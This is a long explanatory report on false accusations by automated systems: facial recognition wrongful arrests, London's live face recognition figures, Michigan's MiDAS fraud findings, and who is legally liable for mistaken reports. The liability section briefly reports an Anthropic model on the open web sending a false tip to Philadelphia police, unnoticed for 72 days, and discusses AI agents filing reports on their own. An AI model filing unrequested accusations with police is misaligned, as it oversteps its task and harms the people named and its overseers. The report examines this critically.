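| Randal "Quran" Reid, of Georgia | Jefferson Parish sheriff, Louisiana | Nearly a week | $200,000 settlement in 2025 |
| Ms Williams, arrested over a crime in Maryland | Maryland police | Six months | Civil liberties lawyers wrote to three police departments |
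| A North Carolina man | Jacksonville sheriff, Florida | Three months | Charges dropped |
| Angela Lipps, of Tennessee | Fargo police, North Dakota | Nearly six months | Charges dropped; lawsuit pending |

The information on Reid's settlement comes from Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The next two rows come from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights group that represents several of those arrested. The North Carolina man lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU of Florida. He has said he spent more than 50 days in jail.

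An earlier group of cases came from Detroit. Robert Williams sued the city's police in 2021 after a facial recognition match from a bad photograph led them to arrest him for a shoplifting he had not committed (Robertson, *Detroit man sues police for wrongfully arresting him based on facial recognition*). By September 2023, at least five Black plaintiffs had sued American police over such arrests, three of them in Detroit (Fortune, 2023). One of the plaintiffs was eight months pregnant when police accused her of a carjacking.

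Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, says there have been at least 16 known wrongful arrests. The true number could be higher, because people can complain about a false match only if they learn of it. According to the ACLU of Georgia, the Maryland police concealed their use of face recognition from the court that issued the warrant for Ms Williams. An ACLU lawyer has said that some police deliberately avoid making notes about using it. The 16 cases also don't show how often matches are wrong, because American police publish no national count of searches or of the correct arrests that followed.

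### The checks that detectives skipped

The match that put Lipps in jail came from an investigator in West Fargo, a neighbouring city, who ran a picture from a fake identity card through Clearview AI's software. The software returned Lipps' social-media photo. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Fargo's detectives also saw the match and did seek charges. Their police chief later said they had wrongly assumed that someone had also run the surveillance photographs of the thief through the system.

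That assumption mattered because a match with a picture on a forged card shows, at best, whose face is on the card, and a thief can put anyone's face there. Even a correct match would not have identified the person at the bank counter. According to the lawsuit, the surveillance footage showed a woman with different features and without Lipps' neck tattoo. Lipps lived about 1,200 miles away, yet the lawsuit alleges that the detective failed to review financial and travel records.

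Police in Florida were looking for a man who was a "regular" at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, and face recognition pointed to Robert Dillon, who lived five hours away. Dillon told them he had never been to the town, and a search of licence-plate records found no trace of his car near the restaurant. The police mentioned none of this when they applied for a warrant, according to the ACLU of Florida, which is suing on his behalf.

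Rules against relying on a match alone did not prevent these arrests. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that West Fargo and North Dakota policies both prohibited this. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, also treats matches only as leads, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. One of its detectives arrested him over a fraudulent cheque in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his claim against the detective go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

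A November 2026 report by a British police inspectorate examined the routine use of retrospective facial recognition searches, which UK forces request more than 300,000 times a year. Inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. About a third of officers either thought a match met the legal standard for identification evidence, which it does not, or were unsure. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes much police use of the technology, highlights the finding that some officers treated match scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries.

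This is good evidence of automation bias, though some of it can be explained in other ways. Some officers had never learned what a match means. In a Home Office survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year, but only 13% of eligible users took part, so the true share could be quite different. The Fargo detectives may have trusted their colleagues more than the software, since they believed West Fargo had checked more than it had.

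The checks are worth a lot of effort. In the example of 1,000 searches, detectives had 475 right names and 200 wrong ones. If checking bank, phone or work records cleared 90% of the innocent people and none of the guilty, 20 wrong names would remain and precision would rise from 70% to 96%.

### Why most of London's alerts are correct

London's Metropolitan Police uses live face recognition from vans and, in Croydon, from cameras on street furniture. Officers stand nearby and respond to alerts. The force says it compiles a watchlist for each deployment no more than 24 hours in advance and deletes it afterwards. In early January 2026, the lists contained about 16,800 entries and the threshold for an alert was 0.64, according to the force's own log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

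As of early November 2026, the force's latest annual report covered September 2024 to September 2025 (Biometric Update, *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*). In that year the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Police made 962 arrests. There were 2,077 alerts in total (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*).

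The false-alert rate is therefore about 1 in 300,000 faces, or 0.0003%. Precision is 2,067 out of 2,077, or 99.5%. Precision could be lower at the same false-alert rate in places where fewer passers-by are on the list. About 1 passer-by in 1,450 set off a correct alert, which makes people on the list about 70 times as common as violent planners among the invented chatbot company's users. If only 1 passer-by in 100,000 had been on the list, the cameras would have raised at most 30 correct alerts alongside the ten false ones, a precision of 75% or less.

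The Met raises the base rate by deploying the cameras at crime hotspots and choosing watchlists of people who might plausibly be there. More than 60% of those arrested in the Croydon pilot had offended in Croydon, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

In a trial at London railway stations from February to July 2026, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial cost more than £320,000. The cameras probably made no more mistakes than usual, since the Met's error rate would produce one or two false alerts among that many faces. There were probably no correct alerts because nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras, but it's also possible that wanted people did pass and the software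 missed them.

Longer watchlists would produce more false alerts in London. If the lists in 2024–25 were as long as those of January 2026, the cameras made about 50 billion comparisons during the year, and roughly one in five billion produced a false alert. At the same threshold, a list ten times as long would produce about 100 false alerts a year. If none of the added people ever walked past the cameras, precision would fall to 95%.

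Mistakes in London also did less harm than those in the American cases. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The person who triggers an alert is in front of an officer, who can ask for identification on the spot, whereas Lipps was more than a thousand miles from the detective who suspected her.

### What London's figures omit

A precision of 99.5% means that nearly every alert picked out the right person. The police didn't necessarily have a reason to arrest that person, and fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the list because of court-imposed conditions, such as those on sex offenders, and an officer may only have wanted to check that they were complying.

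The Met's log records 33 alerts from four deployments in the first days of January 2026, none of them marked as false. Fifteen led to an arrest, four to some other outcome and 14 to no action. The log does not record why officers took no action. If someone's warrant had already been cancelled, for example, the match would be right but the suspicion wrong, and the log would still count the alert as true. One of the 33 alerts is listed as true although officers did not confirm it, so the count of correct alerts depends partly on their judgement.

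The figures also leave out people on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed, so nobody can calculate the system's sensitivity from its ordinary use. To measure it, police would have to send volunteers whose pictures are on the list past the cameras. Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, complains in the critical report *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Met doesn't disclose the full cost of the deployments, which makes it hard to say whether the force could catch more people by spending the same money differently.

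The Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts among more than three million faces "last year", while Biometric Update gives 4.2 million faces for the same year. The false alert rate would be between about 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 350,000, so the disagreement hardly matters for accuracy. More importantly, all these figures concern live cameras. The claim that nobody has been arrested because of a false alert doesn't cover retrospective searches, the kind the inspectorate criticised.

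### Eight of the ten were black

Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were black. The Met called this a very small sample and said no imbalance between groups was statistically significant.

The Met's statement is hard to accept unless black people made up close to half of those at risk of a false alert. If they made up half, chance alone would produce eight or more black people among ten false alerts about 5% of the time, which is borderline by the usual standard for statistical significance. If they made up a fifth, it would happen about one time in 13,000.

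Black people could be at greater risk of a false alert without being that large a share of the crowd. A passer-by is most likely to be confused with people who look similar, so if many of the pictures on a watchlist are of black people, a black passer-by is compared with more potential lookalikes. This would raise the number of false alerts even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. The remedy would then involve changing who goes on the list as well as the software. To tell the explanations apart, the Met would need to publish the ethnic make-up of its lists and of the crowds it scans.

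Eight people a year is few for a city the size of London, but the Met is increasing its deployments, and any difference between groups would grow with them.

### The man stopped in place of his brother

In February 2024, cameras in central London flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, the software had mistaken him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him, and he told the BBC the experience was "intimidating" and "aggressive". Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* describes the stop as prolonged.

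False matches between relatives are predictable, and an officer comparing two brothers' faces may well make the same mistake as the software. Identity documents can clear the wrongly matched brother only if the officer believes them, which is harder when the brothers share a surname and perhaps an address.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy on live face recognition in the High Court. On 21 April 2026, the court ruled that the policy was lawful and contained enough constraints to prevent abuse. It also held that the risk of race discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. That phrase describes how the claimants argued their case, and is not a finding that the cameras treat everyone equally. *Just saying…5 things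 the High Court in the Thompson case*, by Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, points out that the judges considered only the legal issues Thompson had asked them to decide. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Starkey's *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (2026).

The government has since announced a specific law on police face recognition and an independent body that could pause deployments. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* describes a six-month trial in which 100 Met officers use handheld face recognition. An officer photographs someone and compares the picture with the force's custody photographs instead of a list drawn up for the day. On the street, officers may do this only if they believe the person has committed an offence, and the person has refused to give a name or is suspected of giving a false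 one. The restriction raises the chance that a match is right, but the person may already look like a suspect before the software returns a result.

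## Michigan's automated findings of benefit fraud

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan looked for unemployment fraud with software that applied fixed rules supplied by the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. The software used no machine learning, and a federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The case is relevant here because the software accused tens of thousands of people in under two years, the state later counted how many of the accusations were wrong, and a court ruled that the accused could sue the state for damages.

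In Michigan, the same program detected a discrepancy, found the person guilty of fraud and started collecting the money. When OpenAI refers a user, by contrast, the police still decide what to do.

### From a mismatch to a debt

The program, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked.

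1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had told the agency, and flagged cases where the two didn't match.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen to deal with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came in time, it recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that she hadn't given false information on purpose.
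4. It sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest and then had the tax authorities hand over the claimant's refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS could not judge intent. It treated both honest mistakes on forms and deliberate lies as mismatches.

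Some mismatches occurred when the claimant had made no mistake. CSG, a consulting company that advised the agency, had recommended averaging a person's earnings over a period if the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The agency adopted this practice, which it called income spreading. Suppose a woman draws benefits for ten weeks, then finds a job and earns $1,300 a week for the last three weeks of the quarter. Her $3,900 averages out to $300 a week over thirteen weeks, so the agency's figures show a wage in the ten weeks when she truthfully reported none.

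Khadija Cole's notice listed earnings of exactly $733.45 for each of thirteen weeks in the spring of 2014. A salary could also produce identical weekly earnings, but the judge accepted the notice as evidence that her income had been spread evenly across the weeks. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

### The questionnaire

Many of the people MiDAS accused had stopped claiming benefits long before. It searched claims going back up to six years, to as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer had reason to check or to addresses they had left. Kristen Mendyk's went to a house where she no longer lived, and the agency took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds before she learned of the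 accusation, which she said happened in 2017.

Some claimants were partly to blame for missing the messages. Claimants had agreed to keep their addresses up to date, and one, Patti Jo Cahoo, admitted deleting the agency's emails. But people who read the questionnaire might still not have recognized the danger, because it gave no facts about the suspected fraud and didn't warn that failing to answer would count as guilt. CSG had advised the agency to make clear that the form was about fraud, state the possible penalty and make sure people knew they had to answer. The agency ignored this advice but followed CSG's suggestion to offer fewer answers that would clear the claimant, such as that the overpayment resulted from a mistake.

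By the odds formula, an unanswered questionnaire is almost no evidence of fraud if honest and dishonest people are about equally likely to miss it. Suppose 20% of mismatches involve real fraud, and 80% of each group don't answer. Then 80% of the people who don't answer are innocent, but the rule finds all of them guilty. Unlike the false alarms about planned violence, MiDAS's errors didn't depend on the wrongdoing being very rare.

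Answering on time didn't always help. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, but the hearings office sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. In September, it reviewed the information he had submitted, found that he had been entitled to his benefits, and returned the money.

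### How many findings were wrong

MiDAS produced 53,633 findings of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). In 2016, the state and the US Department of Labor reviewed 22,427 of them and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud.

A reversed finding doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. Mendyk conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The penalties and the label of fraudster depended on intent, so if she was telling the truth, she was overpaid but falsely accused of fraud. The reversals among the 20,965 probably include other cases like hers.

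The state auditor found a similar rate in appeals, where judges upheld only 8% of fraud findings, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so this figure would be weak evidence on its own.

The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more findings from the same period. The Associated Press (2017) reported that these cases had been handled by computer with "some staff involvement". By May 2017, the agency had checked about half of them and overturned 47.5% of those it reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Associated Press put the figure at about 44%. WKAR (2017) reported that in August the state announced the result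 for everyone who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

| Findings reviewed | Number reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Made with some staff involvement, as of May 2017 | about half of 28,000 | 44% to 47.5% |
| All fraud penalties without an appeal, August 2017 | over 62,000 | about 70% |

### What the staff added

Taken at face value, the first two rows show that staff involvement improved the odds that a finding was right roughly sixteenfold, from about 1:14 to slightly better than even. Still, nearly half of the people whose cases staff had handled were wrongly accused.

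The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. If the 62,000 cases include the first 22,427, then about 58% of the remaining findings were wrong, a higher share than the agency reported in May. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random. Staff may have handled more of the cases in which a claimant had replied or an employer had complained. If those cases more often involved real fraud, the findings would have been more accurate even without any skill on the reviewers' part.

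"Some staff involvement" could also mean very little involvement. Employees opened Cole's two cases, but the software moved them from "pending" to "closed" within seconds. In Mendyk's cases, the same steps took place between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

Staff who decided cases themselves applied the same rules as the software, so an examiner told to treat a missing reply as proof of fraud would reach the same result however carefully she read the file. Employees' names appear beside every step but one in Michelle Davison's records. The agency had known since December 2014 that her address had changed, but it never resent the questionnaire, and she won her appeal in 2017.

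CSG had instead suggested that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner confirm it. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree, which would have encouraged automation bias by making it less work to agree with the machine. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. Given the results, that hesitation was probably one of the agency's better safeguards.

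A reviewer reduces errors if she can find evidence the software didn't have, for instance by phoning the claimant, and is free to act on it. According to a March 2021 ruling in the same lawsuit by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, employees told the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions switched off around August 2015.

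Michigan law now prohibits findings of fraud based solely on discrepancies a computer has identified, and staff must review every accusation. In 2021, a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that he still got calls every day from people with similar problems. These calls don't measure the error rate, because people without problems don't call him, but they are a reason to measure it again.

### What happened to the people accused

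The penalties turned overpayments, real or not, into debts that people on low incomes couldn't pay. Cahoo's alleged overpayment of $7,095 came with a penalty of $28,380. A woman named Colvin, who had lost her job at a cleaning company and had been eligible for benefits, got a letter demanding more than $13,000, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The state also brought criminal charges in some cases, and dropped them against 186 people in July 2017.

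Cahoo, Mendyk and Cole all filed for bankruptcy in late 2016. Bankruptcy normally cancels many debts, but the agency opposed cancelling Cahoo's and Mendyk's. Employees in its bankruptcy unit assembled the files for the state's lawyers and had no procedure for checking whether a finding of fraud was valid. Mendyk and Cole each signed a settlement in 2017 admitting fraud, and Mendyk agreed to pay $6,793.70. These admissions are weaker evidence than they appear, because someone in bankruptcy may sign to end a dispute she can't afford. This is especially true of Mendyk's, since she maintained that she had made a mistake.

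People who tried to clear their names had trouble reaching anyone who could help. Collections staff told callers with questions about the decision itself to hang up and call customer service, because the agency's policy was not to transfer such calls. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, FOX 17 (2016) reported, citing the state audit.

After the 2017 review, the state began refunding $20.8 million, including tax money the agency took in 2015. Democrats in the state House said this would not make up for the missed rent, foreclosures and bankruptcies, according to Michigan Building Trades.

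### Bauserman's lawsuit

Bauserman sued the agency on 9 September 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position. Teddy Broe, who joined him later, had missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he had stopped using, and the agency took his tax refunds over an alleged debt of more than $8,000. By November 2015, both men had their money back. They continued the case, arguing that the agency had violated the Michigan constitution by taking their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard.

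An appeal court threw out the case in 2017 because the men had sued too late. The state Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, ruling that the six-month time limit began when the agency first took someone's money, not when it issued the finding. This allowed Bauserman's and Broe's claims to proceed, but a third plaintiff lost his. It also excluded most of the other people accused, because only those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 could take part.

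The Supreme Court still had to decide whether people could claim damages from the state for violating its own constitution. On 26 July 2022, it ruled by four votes to three that they could, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the violated right, or another branch already provides a remedy that the court considers adequate. The agency had argued that claimants already had a remedy because the unemployment law let them appeal. The court found that an appeal over benefits was not adequate, because Bauserman and Broe were complaining about how the agency had used MiDAS to take their property. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts could award damages in some cases, and thought this case didn't meet it.

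Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million of taxpayers' money, which the legislature had set aside. A judge gave final approval to the settlement on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

The agency had estimated that the automatic findings affected up to 40,000 people. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the time limit left 8,205 eligible for the settlement, and 3,206 of them filed claims. After lawyers' fees of about $6.6 million and other costs, $13.2 million remained, an average of roughly $4,100 per claimant. The lawyers said everyone would get back more than the agency had seized. The $13.2 million included 969 hardship awards, averaging $4,131, for people who had gone through events such as bankruptcy or eviction.

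### The officials and the vendors

Cahoo and the others sued individual officials and the companies behind MiDAS in federal court. In September 2015, the US Department of Labor had written to Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not decide fraud cases. She replied that her staff had found no such rule. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the state agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that the agency ignored him.

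Neither official had to pay, because the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, granted them qualified immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The judges noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped drawing benefits, and that the agency had sent them notices and offered them an appeal months or years before it took any money. No earlier case had established that this process was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the forms were lawful.

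CSG and FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, argued that the agency had written the rules and they had only followed its instructions. The district court refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, noting that FAST had configured almost the whole system and had promised that it would comply with the law. But the court also refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, so the companies faced claims from only four people. They settled in January 2024 for $180,000, according to the headline of InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, and both insisted that they would have won at trial. Michigan had by then paid FAST more than $51 million, according to Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it*. The case never reached a jury, so it did not decide whether a private company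 must pay damages for the false accusations its software produces.

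## Who answers in law for a mistaken report

Outside Michigan, too, it is often unclear who must pay for a false accusation. One mistaken report can involve the company that sent it, the developer of the software, the employee who approved it and the police who acted on it. In the United States, the accused person usually has to prove some kind of fault as well as the error itself, and the kind of fault depends on whom they sue.

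| Whom the person sues | Typical claim | What he must prove besides the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A company that reported him to police | Defamation | It knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the possibility |
| A company that gave police his messages | Breach of privacy law | It didn't honestly believe there was an emergency |
| A company that reported abuse material | Either of these | It acted with malice or committed intentional misconduct |
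| The developer | Negligence | It was careless, and the harm was foreseeable |
| The reviewing employee | Defamation | The employee knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the possibility |
| A police officer | Unlawful arrest | The officer lacked reasonable grounds and broke a clearly established right |

### Honest mistakes and defamation

To win a defamation case, a person generally has to prove that the company made a false factual statement about him to someone else, that it was at fault, and that the statement harmed him. When a company refers a chatbot conversation, the user often can't prove that it made a false statement. If OpenAI sends the police a transcript and the user did type those words, OpenAI has said something true. The user would have to argue that the referral implied he was dangerous, and a court might treat that as an opinion.

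In most American states, people who report a suspected crime to the police in good faith have a *qualified privilege*, which protects them from liability for defamation if they turn out to be mistaken. Without it, a witness who wasn't completely sure might keep quiet. The protection is "qualified" because people lose it if they abuse it, typically by reporting something they know is false.

The good-faith privilege suits a neighbour who makes one call in her life better than a company that makes hundreds of referrals a year. In the invented chatbot company, 45% of the careful reviewers' reports to the police were correct, compared with 14% of the less careful reviewers' reports. Good faith depends on what the reporter believed at the time, so both groups could have sent every report in good faith even though most of them were wrong.

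### Handing over a private conversation

A separate claim concerns privacy. *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that the Stored Communications Act generally forbids online services to voluntarily disclose the contents of users' communications. Users can sue over a disclosure that no exception covers. One exception, in *18 U.S.C. § 2702*, lets a provider give messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. Another clause allows the same for customer records, such as a name and address.

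Cheon and colleagues left open whether the Act applies to AI chatbots. If it doesn't, a ChatGPT user has no claim under it, and OpenAI needs no exception to send the user's messages to the police. If it does, the exceptions are narrower than some companies' policies. Anthropic reserves the right to report threats of serious harm to property, which the emergency exception doesn't mention. Another exception lets a provider disclose messages to protect its own rights and property. That would probably cover a threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, but not a threat to burn down someone else's empty warehouse.

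Courts have been lenient about good faith. Alexander sued Verizon under the Act after it disclosed information to an officer who had told the company there was an emergency. In *Matthew Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, LLC*, a federal appeals court agreed that the company's good-faith reliance on the officer gave it immunity and a complete defence (Elrod, 2017). When a company refers a chat on its own initiative, it has no officer's word to rely on. A court would have to ask what the reviewer had read and whether she really believed someone was in danger.

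The Act's good-faith defence also applies to claims under "any other law", so it could defeat a defamation suit. But the defence depends on what the company relied on, which a judge usually can't determine from the complaint alone. A wrongly reported user might therefore get to see the company's internal records, even if he eventually loses.

### Verizon's report about William Lawshe

Companies have more protection when they report child sexual abuse material, because Congress also punishes them for not reporting it. Under *18 U.S.C. § 2258A*, last amended in December 2025, a company must report an apparent violation to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of the facts. A company with at least 100 million monthly users risks a fine of up to $850,000 for a first wilful failure to report and $1 million for later ones. Until 2024, the limits were $150,000 and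 $300,000.

In return, *18 U.S.C. § 2258B* bars civil claims and criminal charges against the company, or its directors, employees and agents, that arise from this reporting. Federal law gives NCMEC similar immunity. A wrongly reported person can sue only if the company committed intentional misconduct, acted with *actual malice*, recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of physical injury, or acted for an unrelated purpose. In defamation law, actual malice means making a statement knowing it is false, or with reckless disregard for whether it is, and doesn't require spite.

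Mark, the San Francisco father whose medical photos Google reported, would have struggled to meet any of these conditions, because nothing suggests that Google's reviewers doubted the report.

William Lawshe had a better case. He stored legal adult pornography in Verizon's cloud, which a contractor, Synchronoss, ran. He alleges that Synchronoss compared customers' files with lists of digital fingerprints and reported matches instantly, without anyone looking at the pictures. It reported one of his pictures in October 2022 and another in January 2023, and the second report led to his arrest. He says both pictures obviously showed adults, and he later got the charges dropped.

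If Lawshe is right, the matching software correctly matched his files to files on the list, and the mistake came from how those files were labeled. NCMEC had tagged the first picture as "apparent" abuse material, a term the industry uses when a child is clearly visible, and the second as "unconfirmed", meaning that nobody could readily tell the person's age.

In *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc. et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the two reports differently in February 2025. The "apparent" tag on the first picture obliged the companies to report it, so they had immunity even if the tag was wrong. The "unconfirmed" tag on the second did not give them enough information to create a duty to report. On the facts Lawshe alleged, the second report was therefore voluntary and the immunity didn't cover it. The judge distinguished mistaken reports, which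 Congress meant to protect, from unfounded ones.

The second report also stated that Synchronoss had viewed the whole picture and that the picture showed a prepubescent child. If nobody had looked, those statements were at least reckless. The judge found this enough for the claim to continue even if the companies had a duty to report.

Lawshe compared the companies to someone who knows that one package in ten contains a bomb and mails all ten. His claim over the first report failed partly because he gave no facts from which the judge could infer how often the reports were wrong. Companies seldom publish that rate, so a customer may need it to start a lawsuit but be able to get it only by suing.

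Lawshe and the companies settled in January 2026. The court vacated the order on 2 February at their joint request, so it no longer has legal force. It would not have bound other judges anyway, and lawyers for future plaintiffs can still use its reasoning. That reasoning is weak in at least one place, because the judge read section 2258A as authorising only mandatory reports, but the section also says that companies "may" report certain other facts.

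### When the software acted without instructions

Since 1 January 2026, *California Civil Code § 1714.46* (2025) has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A developer therefore can't defend itself there by saying that it never told its AI agent to accuse anyone. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives defamatory content as an example of the harms the law covers. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had already tried the autonomy argument.

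The law removes an excuse but doesn't create a new claim. If an agent accused a man of murder, he would still have to prove that the developer was at fault and that the accusation harmed him. The developer could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the accusation or that someone else caused the harm. The first argument has become harder to make since an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, because developers now know that an agent on the open web may fill in a police form.

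Fault is hard to prove when a model writes the accusation, because fault in defamation law depends on what the defendant knew. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the Philadelphia tip until 72 days after the model sent it. If the tip had named a man, he would have had to show that the company carelessly let the model use live websites, or that it waited too long to correct the tip after finding it. A qualified privilege would have made his case even harder if the court required proof that a person knew the accusation was false.

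Lawshe also argued that a match by software can't give a company "actual knowledge", since no human being is aware of it. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida didn't decide the point because he had cited no case that supported it. To be consistent, if a program's output counts as the company's knowledge when that triggers immunity, the program's records should also count as the company's knowledge when they show that a report is false.

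A Canadian tribunal has rejected an argument similar to the one California bars. Air Canada claimed that it wasn't responsible for its website assistant's wrong guidance on bereavement fares, and the tribunal ordered it to pay compensation, according to The Sunday Signal's *When the Machine Knows Too Much*. But that case involved the airline's own customer. Someone named in a false tip may have no relationship with the company whose agent sent it, and may first have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care.

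Criminal law doesn't cover false reports by AI agents. American laws against false reports generally punish people who know that what they report is untrue. The Philadelphia man charged over the 2014 murder tip could face such a charge because prosecutors could allege that he invented the story. Quinlan (2025) reports in *11th Circ. Grants Cop Immunity Over Repeat 911 Caller Arrest* that a woman arrested in another case had repeatedly called 911 about gunfire she knew came from a legal shooting range. A court can't convict an AI agent, and the staff who run it usually don't know that it is lying. To cover such cases, legislators would have to make it an offence for a company to be careless with its agents.

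An EU directive protects whistleblowers from retaliation. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether it covers people who delegate whistleblowing to an AI agent or set up a system that escalates reports automatically. They think legislators also need to settle who is liable when such a report is wrongful. Protecting the creators of these systems but leaving liability undecided would encourage people to build them without giving the accused anyone to sue.

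### The reviewer and the officer

An employee who approves a report is rarely worth suing, partly because the employer has more money. Section 2258B also protects employees as well as their companies, and a reviewer who honestly misread a conversation would usually have the same privilege as anyone else who contacts the police.

The reviewer matters more as evidence in the company's favour. Verizon and Synchronoss were in trouble partly because nobody seemed to have looked at Lawshe's picture. If a reviewer looks, even briefly, the company can argue that it sincerely believed its report. A reviewer who clears 200 alerts an hour spends 18 seconds on each, and whether that counts as good faith or recklessness would depend on the court. Even so, a company that wants legal protection has a stronger reason to hire one reviewer than to hire enough to examine each alert carefully.

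Police officers can lawfully arrest an innocent person if they have *probable cause*, meaning that the facts they know give them reasonable grounds to suspect the person of a crime. American courts haven't defined probable cause as a percentage, and officers who receive a company's report seldom know what share of such reports are correct, so they may not know whether most are right.

Officers who lacked probable cause can still claim qualified immunity, which also protected the Michigan officials. Quinlan reports that an appeals court granted it to the two officers who arrested the 911 caller. A plaintiff has a better chance if he can show that officers ignored evidence in his favour. The lawsuit over the Jacksonville Beach arrest alleges that the police left the licence-plate search out of their warrant application. He can also sue the city, which has no qualified immunity, but he has to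 show that its policy or custom caused the violation.

The reviewer believed she saw a threat, the company believed the reviewer, and the police believed the company. If all of them were honest and reasonably careful, these protections may prevent the accused person from recovering anything, even if the mistake is proven and he spent weeks in jail.

### Correcting personal data in Europe

Under European data-protection law, a wrongly accused person can bring a claim regardless of anyone's state of mind. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that processes personal data to keep it accurate and to correct or delete any errors. Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds about them.

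The privacy group noyb used both rights for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT described as a murderer. In a complaint, it asked Norway's data-protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false data about him and ensure that ChatGPT can't generate a similar story about someone else, according to PC Gamer. OpenAI had updated the model, and it no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model and that nobody could be sure without retraining it.

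The complaint shows how badly these rights fit a language model, which may hold no record that says "Holmen killed his sons". The model may have generated the story when he typed his name, in which case there is no entry to delete and the model could produce another story. A referral leaves much clearer records, including a saved message, a reviewer's note and an email to the police, so a right to correction should be easier to enforce for referrals than it was for Holmen.

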